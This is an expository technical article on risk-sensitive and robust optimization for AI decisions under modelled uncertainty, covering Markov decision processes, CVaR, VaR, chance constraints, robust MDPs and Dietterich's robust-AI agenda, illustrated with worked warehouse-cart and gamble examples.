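# Risk-sensitive objectives and robust optimization for AI decisions under modelled uncertainty

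## Known uncertainty in sequential decisions and the remedies proposed for it

Risk-sensitive optimization and robust optimization are methods for choosing actions when the results are uncertain and the designer has modelled that uncertainty. Ordinary planning software and most reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a numerical reward) optimize for the best average result. A risk-sensitive method gives extra weight to bad results. A robust method aims for behaviour that still does well if the model's numbers are somewhat wrong. A chance constraint usually keeps the average as the goal but limits the probability of a specified failure. These methods come from operations research and finance, and AI researchers later adopted them for systems whose mistakes have serious consequences.

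### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, including a start state, a finite set of actions, a reward for acting, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may depend on the whole history so far and may randomize. The return is the total reward of one run, sometimes with later rewards discounted.

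In an invented example, a warehouse cart has to cover two legs and can take each one fast or slow. A completed fast leg earns 10 and a slow leg earns 6. Slow legs never fail, but a fast leg ends in a breakdown with probability 0.1, which earns nothing for that leg and ends the run.

Dynamic programming finds the policy with the highest mean by working backwards. From the halfway point, going fast is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and going slow is worth 6, so fast is better. From the start, going fast is worth 0.9 × (10 + 9) = 17.1 and going slow is worth 6 + 9 = 15, so fast is better again. The method takes little computation because, as Suilen and colleagues note, many objectives of this kind have a best policy that depends only on the current state and involves no randomizing.

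No actual run returns 17.1, though. The return is a random variable, and each policy gives it a different distribution:

| First leg, second leg | Possible returns (breakdown rate 0.1) | Mean | Mean of the worst tenth | Mean if the breakdown rate is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | 0 (10%), 10 (9%), 20 (81%) | 17.1 | 0 | 11.9 |
| Slow, fast | 6 (10%), 16 (90%) | 15 | 6 | 13 |
| Fast, slow | 0 (10%), 16 (90%) | 14.4 | 0 | 11.2 |
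| Slow, slow | 12 (always) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The policy with the highest mean return yields nothing in one run out of ten. Whether that matters depends largely on how often the decision repeats. A company with a thousand carts will average close to 17.1 per run and can reasonably ignore the spread. Someone who gets a single run, or for whom a zero means ruin, never receives that average and may well prefer a guaranteed 12.

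### Randomness in the outcome and doubt about the model

Everything in the first four columns depends on the assumption that the breakdown rate is exactly 0.1. Outcomes still vary under that assumption, and this variation is called outcome randomness, or "aleatoric uncertainty" in the technical literature. Further study cannot remove it because it comes from the process itself rather than from incomplete knowledge of it.

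Suppose the designer estimated the breakdown rate of 0.1 from ten trial trips with one breakdown. If the true rate were 0.3, ten trips would still show one breakdown or none about 15 percent of the time, so 0.3 is plausible. The last column shows the results at that rate. The policy that looked best drops to 11.9, below even the most cautious one, and the best choice becomes slow on the first leg and fast on the second. Uncertainty about the model's own probabilities is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces it, but averaging over a thousand carts does not, because an error in the breakdown rate affects them all.

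Suilen and colleagues call the assumption of precisely known transition probabilities "often prohibitive in practice". In reinforcement learning, the probabilities have to come from data. In formal verification, where engineers try to prove properties of a system, the full model is often too large to build, so they sample from it, which introduces sampling error.

Researchers mostly treated the two uncertainties separately. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) describes risk-sensitive MDPs as dealing with variability in the result, and robust MDPs as dealing with errors in the model's parameters. Neither deals with a flooded aisle, because the cart's MDP has no state for one and adjusting the breakdown rate doesn't add one.

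### Dietterich's agenda for robust AI

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, did the most to present these methods as a programme for AI. In his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), at its conference in Phoenix in February 2016, he asked how AI systems could cope with what they do not know. VideoLectures' *30th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Phoenix 2016* (2017) includes the recording, and *AI Magazine* printed the text in 2017.

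Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, starts from applications where errors can kill people or wreck infrastructure: self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading, the power grid and autonomous weapons. He lists five things such systems must withstand: operator error, badly stated goals, cyberattack, errors in the parts of the world the system models, and whatever the model omits. He addresses only the last two, which he classes as "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" respectively.

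Dietterich gives two reasons why an AI system cannot model everything and will therefore always act on a model that is incomplete and partly wrong. First, every action has endless preconditions and consequences. A car starts, for example, only if there is no potato in the tail pipe. Second, as a rough rule, the error of a learned model grows with its complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an impossible quantity of data.

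In a linear program, where the goal and the limits are both linear formulas, the best solution typically sits on the boundary of the feasible region, the set of plans that respect all the limits. According to Dietterich, this is "precisely where the model is most likely to be incorrect". He offers no proof or data that the model is less accurate there, and the claim is more convincing as a point about slack. A plan that uses 100 units of charge from a battery rated at 100 fails if the battery holds 99, while a plan that uses 90 does not. Optimizers also favour options whose value the model happens to overestimate, an effect close to overfitting, which is Dietterich's machine-learning example. With a true breakdown rate of 0.1, ten trial trips will show no breakdowns about 35 percent of the time, and a planner working from such a sample would credit the fast policy with a return of 20 when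 its real mean is 17.1.

Dietterich proposes optimizing against an imaginary adversary. The designer states a range for each uncertain number, the adversary picks the most damaging values within those ranges, and the planner looks for the plan that performs best against this adversary. Without a further limit, this often gives very poor plans, because the adversary can set every number to its worst value at once. Dietterich (2017) calls such solutions "too conservative" in *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for another talk that year. He therefore gives the adversary a budget, B, which caps the total change across all the numbers. When B is zero, the planner trusts its best estimates completely. Solving the problem again for larger and larger B shows how much performance is lost with each increase in protection. If linear constraints define the ranges, the problem remains a linear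 program and is easy to solve.

For sequential decisions, he considers risk, using retirement saving and endangered species management as examples. In the species example, the expected total reward may look good even though the species goes extinct 25 percent of the time. That figure is hypothetical, but the example is apt because extinction is irreversible. He recommends conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) as the objective, which is the average return over the worst fraction alpha of outcomes. The fourth column of the cart table shows CVaR at alpha = 0.1.

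Dietterich illustrates CVaR maximization with two curves of returns on a scale from 0 to 8. The worst tenth of outcomes averages 3.06 under the first policy and 3.94 under the policy that maximizes CVaR at alpha = 0.1, an improvement of 29 percent. In exchange, the second policy gives up what he calls "a significant amount of up-side reward", but he does not say how much. He gives no mean for either curve and names no task behind them, so the figure explains the idea but is not evidence of how much reward is lost in practice.

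Dietterich included CVaR in a talk about faulty models because of a theorem by Chow and colleagues. It shows that the policy with the best CVaR is also the best policy against an adversary who can reweight the transition probabilities within a budget. Dietterich concluded, "Acting conservatively confers robustness!" This is true for errors of a stated size in probabilities the model already contains, but a quick reader could take the slogan to claim much more.

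His other two ideas for the known unknowns were regularization, which penalizes complicated models during training, and inference methods that carry a distribution over the model's parameters, or a set of distributions, through to the decision. He did not include chance constraints. For the unknown unknowns, he proposed detecting when a model has failed, using causal models, keeping a portfolio of different methods, and enlarging the model.

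The agenda had a direct link to AI safety, because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on risks from advanced AI, partly supported the address. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) gives the recommended grant as $200,000. However, the funded project concerned detecting and explaining anomalies, which belongs to the unmodelled half of the problem. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, wrote in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that he had discovered the address belatedly and found its eight suggestions "well worth reading".

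Dietterich later gave the mathematics a smaller role. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, still recommends minimizing down-side risk to protect against model error, but as one technique within a human organization that watches for near misses and can halt operations. In slides from a later talk, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he rephrases the earlier advice as a question: "Always plan conservatively to be robust to model errors?" He lists robust optimization and CVaR there as existing work on finding repairs and workarounds when something goes wrong, and grades the state of the art for this in autonomous systems an F.

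### Where the methods came from

All of the remedies predate 2016. The oldest is the chance constraint, which Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented in *Chance-Constrained Programming* as a way to plan over time under uncertainty, with an industrial example. Howard and Matheson (1972) introduced risk into the MDP in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They maximized the "certain equivalent" of the reward, the sure amount that a decision maker with a fixed attitude to risk would accept in place of the gamble, and adapted dynamic programming to compute it for processes of finite and infinite duration.

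CVaR optimization came from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to find the portfolio with the best CVaR. Their method often reduces to linear programming, which made the measure practical for portfolios with many instruments.

A robust MDP replaces the single estimate of the transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, and a policy's value is its value under the worst member of that set. Satia and Lave applied this worst-case approach to uncertain transition probabilities in 1973, and White and Eldeib took it up again in 1994. The robust MDP is usually dated to 2005. Iyengar (2005) proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over to this setting if the set has a suitable structure, and Nilim and El Ghaoui published a closely related treatment the same year. Iyengar had submitted an earlier version of the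 2005 paper, *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), as a technical report in December 2002.

### Two open questions

These results concern models with an explicit list of states and a probability for each transition. Chow and colleagues tested their CVaR method on planning a path across a grid with thousands of states, and believed it was the first algorithm to find globally optimal policies for CVaR problems of any real size. The computation can be hard even for such models. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, still describe the discounted problem with no fixed end as challenging, because the best policy may prescribe different actions in the same state at different times. Deep reinforcement learning deals with problems that have far too many states to list, so it uses neural networks in place of tables,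 and it often has no explicit transition probabilities for an adversary to perturb. The next question is whether deep reinforcement learning methods with the same names as these remedies still do what the originals did.

The other question is why the remedies failed where they did, and the cart example shows two ways they can fail. Suppose the true breakdown rate is 0.1 and the designer guards against every rate up to 0.5. The worst-case calculation then picks the slow policy, which earns 12, when the fast policy would have earned 17.1. Now suppose the true rate is 0.3 and the designer guards only against rates up to 0.2. The same calculation picks the fast policy, which has a mean of at least 14.4 for rates in that range, but the cart earns 11.9. How often do real systems guard against too wide or too narrow a range, and can anyone tell beforehand which error they are making?

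## Choosing between average, tail, worst-case and failure-probability criteria

A single decision is enough to show how the criteria differ, although the cart had to make two in a row. Action A returns 100, or −400 if it fails, which happens with probability 0.05. Action B returns 60, or −100 if it fails, which happens with probability 0.01. These probabilities are best estimates from limited data, and the designer thinks the true ones could be as high as 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B.

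The mean return is 75 for A (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400) and 58.4 for B (0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 100). Anyone who trusts the estimates and cares only about the average would choose A.

### Two measures of the bad tail

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level alpha is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction alpha of outcomes. At alpha = 0.1, A's failures make up only half of its worst tenth of outcomes, so the boundary falls among the successes and A's VaR is 100. B's VaR is 60, so A ranks higher on this criterion too. It would still rank higher if its failures lost four million, because VaR does not depend on how far returns fall below the boundary.

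VaR can also jump as alpha changes, and A's VaR at exactly alpha = 0.05 depends on the convention. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) uses the lowest return z such that outcomes at or below z have a probability of at least alpha, which gives −400. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) requires that probability to be greater than alpha, which gives 100.

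CVaR averages the whole tail. A's worst tenth is half failures and half successes, so its CVaR at alpha = 0.1 is (0.05 × −400 + 0.05 × 100) / 0.1 = −150. B's worst tenth is mostly successes, and its CVaR is (0.01 × −100 + 0.09 × 60) / 0.1 = 44. B has the higher CVaR at this level and at every other alpha below about 0.585, so the choice here doesn't depend on setting alpha precisely.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that avoids locating the tail first. For a return R it reads

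CVaR(R) = the maximum over w of [ w − (1/alpha) × the mean of max(w − R, 0) ].

The formula takes a trial threshold w and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/alpha. For action A, w = 0 gives 0 − 10 × 0.05 × 400 = −200, w = 100 gives 100 − 10 × 0.05 × 500 = −150, and w = 110 gives −240. The maximum is at w = 100, which is A's VaR. The formula is useful because it contains only averages, which a program can estimate from samples, and because the program can search for w and the policy together. Chow and colleagues work with costs, so their version uses a minimum and a plus sign instead.

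### The worst model and the limit on failure

The robust objective keeps the mean but takes it under the least favourable model in the uncertainty set:

maximize over policies [ the minimum, over models in the set, of the mean return ].

With failure probabilities of 0.12 and 0.04, A averages 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 400 = 40 and B averages 0.96 × 60 − 0.04 × 100 = 53.6. B wins, but less securely than on CVaR. A would win if the designer could lower the upper limit on A's failure probability from 0.12 to below about 0.093.

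A chance constraint has a different form:

maximize the mean return, subject to: the probability of failure is at most delta.

With delta at 2 percent, the constraint excludes A and admits B, but B satisfies it only at its estimated failure rate. At 4 percent, the top of its range, B also exceeds the limit, so no action is admissible if the designer requires the 2 percent limit to hold for every model in the set.

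The constraint also does not limit how much is lost in a failure. If each of B's failures lost 4,000 instead of 100, B would still pass, although its mean would drop to 19.4. When "failure" means a return below some threshold, limiting its probability to delta is the same as requiring the VaR at level delta to reach that threshold, so a VaR requirement does not limit the loss either. The same requirement on CVaR is stricter, because the average of the tail cannot exceed its boundary. Even with the original loss of 100, B's worst 2 percent of outcomes average −20, so B would fail a rule requiring that average to be at least zero.

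| Criterion | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75 | 58.4 | A |
| VaR, alpha = 0.1 | 100 | 60 | A |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.1 | −150 | 44 | B |
| Worst-case mean | 40 | 53.6 | B |
| Failure limit of 2%, estimated rates | 5% | 1% | B |
| Failure limit of 2%, worst rates | 12% | 4% | Neither |

### Why CVaR is also a worst-case mean

CVaR and the robust objective both selected B, and a theorem by Chow and colleagues, which Dietterich relied on, relates the two. Under a fixed policy, each possible run is a path through the states, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it. An adversary may multiply each transition probability by a factor, provided that the new probabilities out of any state still sum to one and the factors along any path multiply to no more than 1/alpha. By the theorem, the lowest mean return this adversary can cause equals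 the CVaR at level alpha under the original model.

1. For each path, multiply its factors together and call the product m. The path's new probability is m times its old one, so the new mean is the sum over all paths of old probability × m × return.
2. Each m lies between 0 and 1/alpha, and the new path probabilities sum to one. Conversely, the adversary can produce any collection of m's that meets these two conditions. At each point it sets the chance of a next state to the new probability of all paths that continue that way, divided by the new probability of all paths that share the history so far.
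3. To push the mean down as far as possible, the adversary raises the worst path to its cap of 1/alpha times its old probability, then the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities sum to one. Any other allocation leaves room on a bad path while a better path still has some probability, and shifting probability from the better path to the worse one lowers the mean.
4. The adversary runs out when the paths it has raised had an old probability of alpha in total, since alpha × 1/alpha = 1. (The last path may get only part of its cap.) What remains is the worst fraction alpha of the original outcomes in their original proportions, and their mean is the CVaR.

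In the example, alpha = 0.1 gives a cap of 10. The adversary raises A's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.5, and A's mean becomes 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 400 = −150. It raises B's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.1, and B's mean becomes 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 44. Both means match the CVaR figures.

In step 2, Chow and colleagues used factors that depend only on the time, the current state and the next state. But when two paths with different earnings reach the same state, the adversary may need to treat them differently from then on. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory*, therefore lets the altered probabilities depend on the whole history. The equality then holds for every fixed policy, so the policy with the best CVaR is also the best one against this adversary. Hau and colleagues showed that the algorithm in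 Chow and colleagues' 2015 paper can miss that policy, but their counterexample does not disprove the equality.

The cap of 1/alpha applies to the run as a whole. Applying CVaR afresh at every step instead lets the adversary use the full factor each time. Grand-Clément shows that this amounts to a robust MDP with a rectangular set, in which the adversary picks the worst case separately for each state and action. Chow and colleagues consider such sets very conservative. For example, if a disaster requires two mishaps in a row, each with probability 0.1, a per-step factor of 10 makes the disaster certain, while a whole-run factor of 10 raises its probability only from 0.01 to 0.1.

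But the comparison can go the other way. If each of ten steps has a 1 percent chance of fatal failure, the overall chance is 9.6 percent. The per-step adversary can raise this to 65 percent. The whole-run adversary can raise it to 96 percent, because it can use a factor above 10 at a late step to make up for factors below 1 earlier.

### What caution does not protect against

The adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities, so, as Godbout and Durand note, the perturbations affect only events with nonzero probability. Suppose B has a third outcome that the model omits, a return of −5,000 that replaces a success in 1 percent of runs. B's real mean is then 7.8, against 75 for A. Lowering alpha does not reveal this. It only moves B's CVaR towards −100, the worst return in the model, so the cautious designer still chooses B.

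This counterexample refutes Dietterich's slogan about acting conservatively, as worded, but not his proposal to use CVaR only against known unknowns. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still makes the broader claim, presenting CVaR as a source of robustness to model misspecification in general, based on the same equivalence.

Even for known unknowns, the protection may not fit the designer's actual doubts. The cap limits the ratio by which a probability can rise, so at alpha = 0.1 an outcome with an estimated probability of one in a million can rise only to one in 100,000, yet a small sample is likely to misjudge rare events by a large factor. No single alpha reproduces both ranges in the example, which call for a factor of 2.4 for A and 4 for B. Setting alpha to 0.25 covers B's range exactly, and B's CVaR then equals its worst-case mean of 53.6. But the same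 alpha gives A a failure probability of 0.2, above the designer's limit of 0.12, so A scores 0 instead of 40.

One experiment supports a broader reading of Dietterich's conclusion. Chow and colleagues simulated a vehicle crossing a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles, where 5 percent of moves slipped to a random neighbouring cell. They computed one policy for the mean and another for CVaR at alpha = 0.11, both on the original map. Then they made 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had an even chance of moving to a neighbouring cell, and ran each policy 400 times. The policy for the mean failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's routes scored only about 4 percent worse.

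The theorem does not cover this test, since the original map gave zero probability to a crash in a free cell. The cautious policy probably coped because a route that leaves room for slipping also leaves room for an obstacle one cell out of place. This benefit depends on the unmodelled danger lying close to a modelled one. A new obstacle in the open ground along the cautious route could have stopped the policy just as easily.

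### Coherence, and why VaR lacks it

Risk theorists call a measure "coherent" if it meets four conditions, which Grand-Clément states for returns. A gamble that never pays less than another must not score lower. Adding a sure amount to every outcome must add that amount to the score. Multiplying all returns by a positive number must multiply the score by the same number. A weighted average of two gambles' returns must score at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores, so splitting a stake is never penalized in itself. Papers that work with costs usually state this last condition as subadditivity, which means that the risk of a sum is no greater than the sum of the risks.

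VaR meets the first three conditions but fails the last. If a stake is split equally between three independent copies of action A, the mean is still 75 and a total loss is much less likely. But the chance that at least one copy fails is 14.3 percent, which exceeds alpha = 0.1, so VaR drops from 100 to (100 + 100 − 400) / 3 = −66.7. CVaR improves from −150 to −79. Maximizing VaR can therefore favor concentrating risk in a single disaster whose probability is just below alpha.

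Coherence also explains the link with robust optimization. Grand-Clément gives the standard theorem that every coherent measure is a worst-case mean over some set of probability distributions. Conversely, every worst-case mean satisfies the condition that VaR fails, because the distribution that is worst for a blend cannot be worse for either part than that part's own worst case. So VaR is not a worst-case mean over any set of distributions, and maximizing it cannot have the robust interpretation that maximizing CVaR has.

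Howard and Matheson's certain equivalent, in its usual exponential form, fails a different condition, that multiplying every return by a positive constant should multiply the certain equivalent by the same constant. It can still be described in terms of an adversary who changes the model's probabilities. These changes have no fixed limit, but larger ones carry larger penalties.

### Which criterion fits which problem

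The mean is the right criterion for a case like the fleet of a thousand carts if the losses are tolerable and plenty of data support the probabilities. A's extra 16.6 per run is then worth having. CVaR suits problems where the odds are well established but one bad run does lasting harm, as with a retirement plan. The worst-case mean suits the same fleet when the probability estimates are doubtful. The usefulness of this criterion depends on how the designer derives the uncertainty set from data and how much average performance is worth giving up for protection.

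A chance constraint makes sense when failure is a yes-or-no event and people can't agree how much loss to assign it, or when a regulator has set the limit on its probability. If failures differ in severity, the constraint needs a second condition on severity. If the failure rate is an estimate, the highest plausible rate should be within the limit. If no action then qualifies, as in the example, more testing may help. A run of 149 trials of B without a failure would rule out a rate above 2 percent with 95 percent confidence.

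Often a single run matters and the probabilities are also uncertain. The theorem does not justify using CVaR for both problems at once, because it bounds only the mean. B's CVaR of 44 guarantees that its mean is at least 44 for any failure rate up to 0.1. But the worst tenth of runs can average less than 44 if the failure rate is higher than modelled; at a rate of 0.04, they average −4.

The objective that covers both is the worst-case CVaR:

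maximize over policies [ the minimum, over models in the set, of the CVaR of the return ].

A has a worst-case CVaR of −400, and B has a worst-case CVaR of −4. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) gives a shortcut for uncertainty sets that let any probability grow by a factor of up to K. In these sets, the worst-case CVaR at alpha equals the ordinary CVaR at alpha/K. For B, K is 4, and the ordinary CVaR at 0.025 is −4. The shortcut is exact for a single decision. Ni and Lai also apply it to whole runs with a cap of K at each step, where it is less reliable because the factors multiply. A cap of 1.2 per step lets a ten-step path become about six times as likely, and dividing alpha by 1.2 does not account for that.

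The combined objective has had little study for sequences of decisions. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work computed risk-averse policies mostly for ordinary MDPs rather than robust ones. It treats the robust problem as a game between the planner and the environment, and finds that deciding whether a policy can guarantee a given CVaR is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. This result applies when the uncertainty set is rectangular, each part of the set has finitely many corners, and the return is a total or a long-run average. If the agent sees only part of the state and the process has no fixed end, no algorithm can decide the question in every case.

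A designer who uses the combined objective should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. Alpha should reflect how much bad runs matter even if the model is right, and the set should reflect distrust of the model. Suppose a designer cuts alpha from 0.1 to 0.025 because the data are thin, then adds a set with K = 4 for the same reason. The designer is now maximizing CVaR at 0.025/4 = 0.00625, and at that level B scores −100, the same as if it always failed.

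## Computing a policy with the best conditional value-at-risk

Dynamic programming could solve the cart problem backwards because the mean of a total is the sum of the means. The best way to take the second leg didn't depend on what the cart had earned on the first. The CVaR of a run's total reward is not generally the sum of the CVaRs of its legs, and the best action can depend on how much reward the run has already produced.

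A small change to the cart example shows the dependence. Suppose there is no choice on the first leg, and the customer pays 5 for it with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. The second leg is unchanged. Going slow earns 6 for certain, and going fast earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise.

| After no payment | After a payment of 5 | Possible returns | Mean | CVaR, alpha = 0.1 |
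|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 6 (20%), 11 (80%) | 10 | 6 |
| Fast | Fast | 0 (2%), 5 (8%), 10 (18%), 15 (72%) | 13 | 4 |
| Slow | Fast | 5 (8%), 6 (20%), 15 (72%) | 12.4 | 5.2 |
| Fast | Slow | 0 (2%), 10 (18%), 11 (80%) | 10.6 | 8 |

The best policy goes fast after a missed payment and slow after a payment. A run without the payment is already bad, and going fast raises the total to 10 in nine out of ten such runs. After a payment of 5, going slow guarantees a total of 11, which keeps the run out of the tail. A policy that depends only on the cart's position must act the same way in both cases, and the best conditional value-at-risk it can reach is 6.

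### One tail for the whole run or a new one at every step

The table shows static CVaR, which averages the worst tenth of total returns once, as seen from the start. Iterated CVaR, also called nested or dynamic CVaR, applies the measure at every step. The value of a state is then the reward for the best action plus the CVaR of the next state's value.

On the second leg, going fast has a CVaR of 0 and going slow has a CVaR of 6, so the iterated method selects slow whether or not the first leg paid. The total value at the halfway point is then 6 after a missed payment and 11 after a payment, and the CVaR of those two values is 6. The policy with the best static CVaR has an iterated score of 0, because its 2 percent chance of earning nothing counts in full at each step.

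Ordinary dynamic programming works again for the iterated version of conditional value-at-risk. In *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021) prove that when the task is to reach a goal at the lowest cost, some best policy depends only on the current state, and a backward recursion finds its value. They assume that every policy has some chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, and that the one-step risk measure uses only the current state and its transition probabilities.

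Iterated CVaR is also time-consistent, which means that a planner later makes the choices it planned to make. Static CVaR is not always time-consistent. Under static CVaR, the cart's initial plan is to go fast after a missed payment. But if the payment is missed and the planner recomputes CVaR at 0.1 from there, fast scores 0 and slow scores 6, so it chooses slow instead. A planner that keeps recomputing this way ends up with the slow-slow policy and a static CVaR of 6 instead of 8.

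This matters a great deal for a robot that replans every second or an operator who reviews the risk halfway through, but less for software that computes a policy once and follows it.

The iterated measure can be far too cautious, though. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a certain loss of 4 and a gamble. The gamble pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. One option there normally pays 0, but it loses 5 after four unlucky transitions in a row, each with probability 0.1, counting the one that led to the second choice. At alpha = 0.1, iterated CVaR treats all four as certain and scores the gamble at −5, so an agent using it takes the loss of 4. The static CVaR of the gamble, with that option taken at the second choice, is about −0.005.

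Gagne and Dayan also simulated a grid where leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left costs 2 and falling into lava at the bottom costs 15. Moves to the right slip downwards twice as often as moves to the left. At alpha = 0.18, the iterated policy quits from the starting cell, while the static policy heads for the goal from every cell. A planner that recomputes static CVaR at the same alpha in each cell sets out for the goal and turns back once it has slipped. (They computed the static policy with the 2015 algorithm described below, which does not always find the best one.)

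### Adding the running reward to the state

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a correct method for static CVaR in 2011. As Chow and colleagues summarize the result, a policy needs no further history once the state includes the running total. The method builds on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which expresses CVaR as a search over a threshold w.

1. The designer wants the maximum, over both policies and thresholds, of w − (1/alpha) × the mean shortfall of the return below w. The two maximizations can go in either order, so the designer fixes w first.
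2. For a fixed w, the best policy is the one with the smallest mean shortfall. This is an ordinary mean, so dynamic programming works, provided that the state records how much of the target w is still missing.
3. The planner works backwards. If the cart still needs u on the second leg, going slow leaves a shortfall of u − 6, or none if u is below 6. Going fast leaves an average of 0.1 × u, plus 0.9 × (u − 10) if u is above 10. Slow is better up to about u = 6.67 and fast is better beyond it.
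4. The planner repeats this for other values of w and keeps the best result.

| w | After no payment | After a payment of 5 | Mean shortfall | w − 10 × shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Slow | Slow | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | Fast | Slow | 0.14 | 5.6 |
| 10 | Fast | Slow | 0.2 | 8 |
| 11 | Fast | Slow | 0.4 | 7 |
| 12 | Fast | Fast | 1.16 | 0.4 |

The maximum is 8 at w = 10, with the policy that was best in the first table. The last column also has a second, lower peak, so a search that starts at a low w and climbs would stop at 6 and return the slow-slow policy. The formula has no such false peaks for any single policy, but the best policy changes with w, so the search has to cover the whole range.

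The drawback is the size of the enlarged state space. With whole-number rewards from 0 to 10 and 100 steps, each original state needs up to 1,001 copies, one for each possible total. If rewards can take any value, the total is continuous and the planner has to approximate. Godbout and Durand note that researchers have considered such methods inefficient in practice for this reason, which led many of them to look for something smaller to track.

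### Adding the risk level instead

Chow and colleagues replaced the running reward with the risk level, a number between 0 and 1. Under the best policy in the cart example, the worst tenth of runs make up half of the 20 percent without a payment, so the risk level rises from 0.1 to 0.5 after a missed payment. At that level, fast has a CVaR of 8 and slow has 6, so fast is the better choice. After a payment, none of the runs are in the worst tenth, so the level drops to 0 and only the worst outcome counts, which favours slow.

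The adversary from the equivalence theorem supplies the new levels. At level y, it multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor between 0 and 1/y, and the new level in that state is y times the factor. In terms of rewards and without discounting, the recursion is

V(state, y) = the maximum over actions of [ reward + the minimum over factors of the sum over next states of probability × factor × V(next state, y × factor) ].

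For the modified cart this gives 8, the correct answer. Because the level stays between 0 and 1, a short list of values can approximate the whole range. Chow and colleagues used 21 values per state, spaced logarithmically, and interpolated between them. The adversary's problem then becomes a linear program. A single computation was supposed to yield the best policy for every starting level. It took about two hours on their 64 × 53 grid, which had 3,312 states.

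In the test with shifted obstacles, the cautious policy failed 5 times and the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times. Successful runs cost 18.9 on average for the cautious policy and 18.1 for the risk-neutral one. This 4 percent difference understates the detour, because each move costs 1 but a discount factor of 0.95 shrinks the cost of later moves, so even an endless route would cost only 20. The average costs correspond to roughly ten extra moves on a route of just under 50, or about a fifth more.

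The low collision penalty also made the cautious policy look better by comparison. The penalty was 40 before discounting, so a run that crashed after 30 moves had a total discounted cost of about 24, not much more than a successful run. Minimizing the mean cost therefore did little to discourage routes close to obstacles. Chow and colleagues kept the penalty low because a higher one makes the computation harder. Planning for the mean with a much larger penalty might have avoided many of the same crashes, but they report no such comparison.

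### The 2023 counterexample

Hau and colleagues showed that the recursion is wrong for some problems even when it tracks every risk level exactly. In their example, alpha is 0.5 and a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the planner can choose a gamble, which gives -50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or a safe action, which gives 0.

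Gambling gives −50 in 20 percent of runs, 10 in 50 percent and 100 in 30 percent. The worst half consists of all the −50s and three fifths of the 10s, so the CVaR is (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. Playing safe gives 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its CVaR is 0, which is the best achievable.

The recursion, on the other hand, gives 4. At alpha = 0.5 the adversary can shift the starting probabilities freely between the two states. If z is the new probability of state 1, the risk level there is also z, and the scores are:

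| Probability of state 1 (z) | Gamble | Safe | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the planner has committed to gambling, the adversary picks z = 0.4 and the result is −14. If the planner has committed to safety, the adversary picks z = 1 and the result is 0. But the recursion finds the better action separately for each z before taking the minimum, which in effect lets the planner see the adversary's move before choosing. The adversary can then do no better than z = 0.6. A finer list of risk levels does not fix the error, because it comes from the order of the maximum and the minimum.

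At z = 0.6, the two actions in state 1 also tie, each with a CVaR of 0. The user then gets either the best policy or the one that scores −14, depending on how the program breaks ties. The program reports a value of 4 in both cases.

Godbout and Durand traced the failure further, to the factors that the adversary chooses state by state. These factors have to combine into one consistent reweighting of whole runs, and for some policies that depend on the risk level, no such combination exists. They prove that the recursion's value for such a policy is never below its true static CVaR. Apart from interpolation error, the recursion can therefore err only by overestimating, which is the wrong direction for a safety method. They also construct an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting level, and they advise training a separate policy for the level that the user wants.

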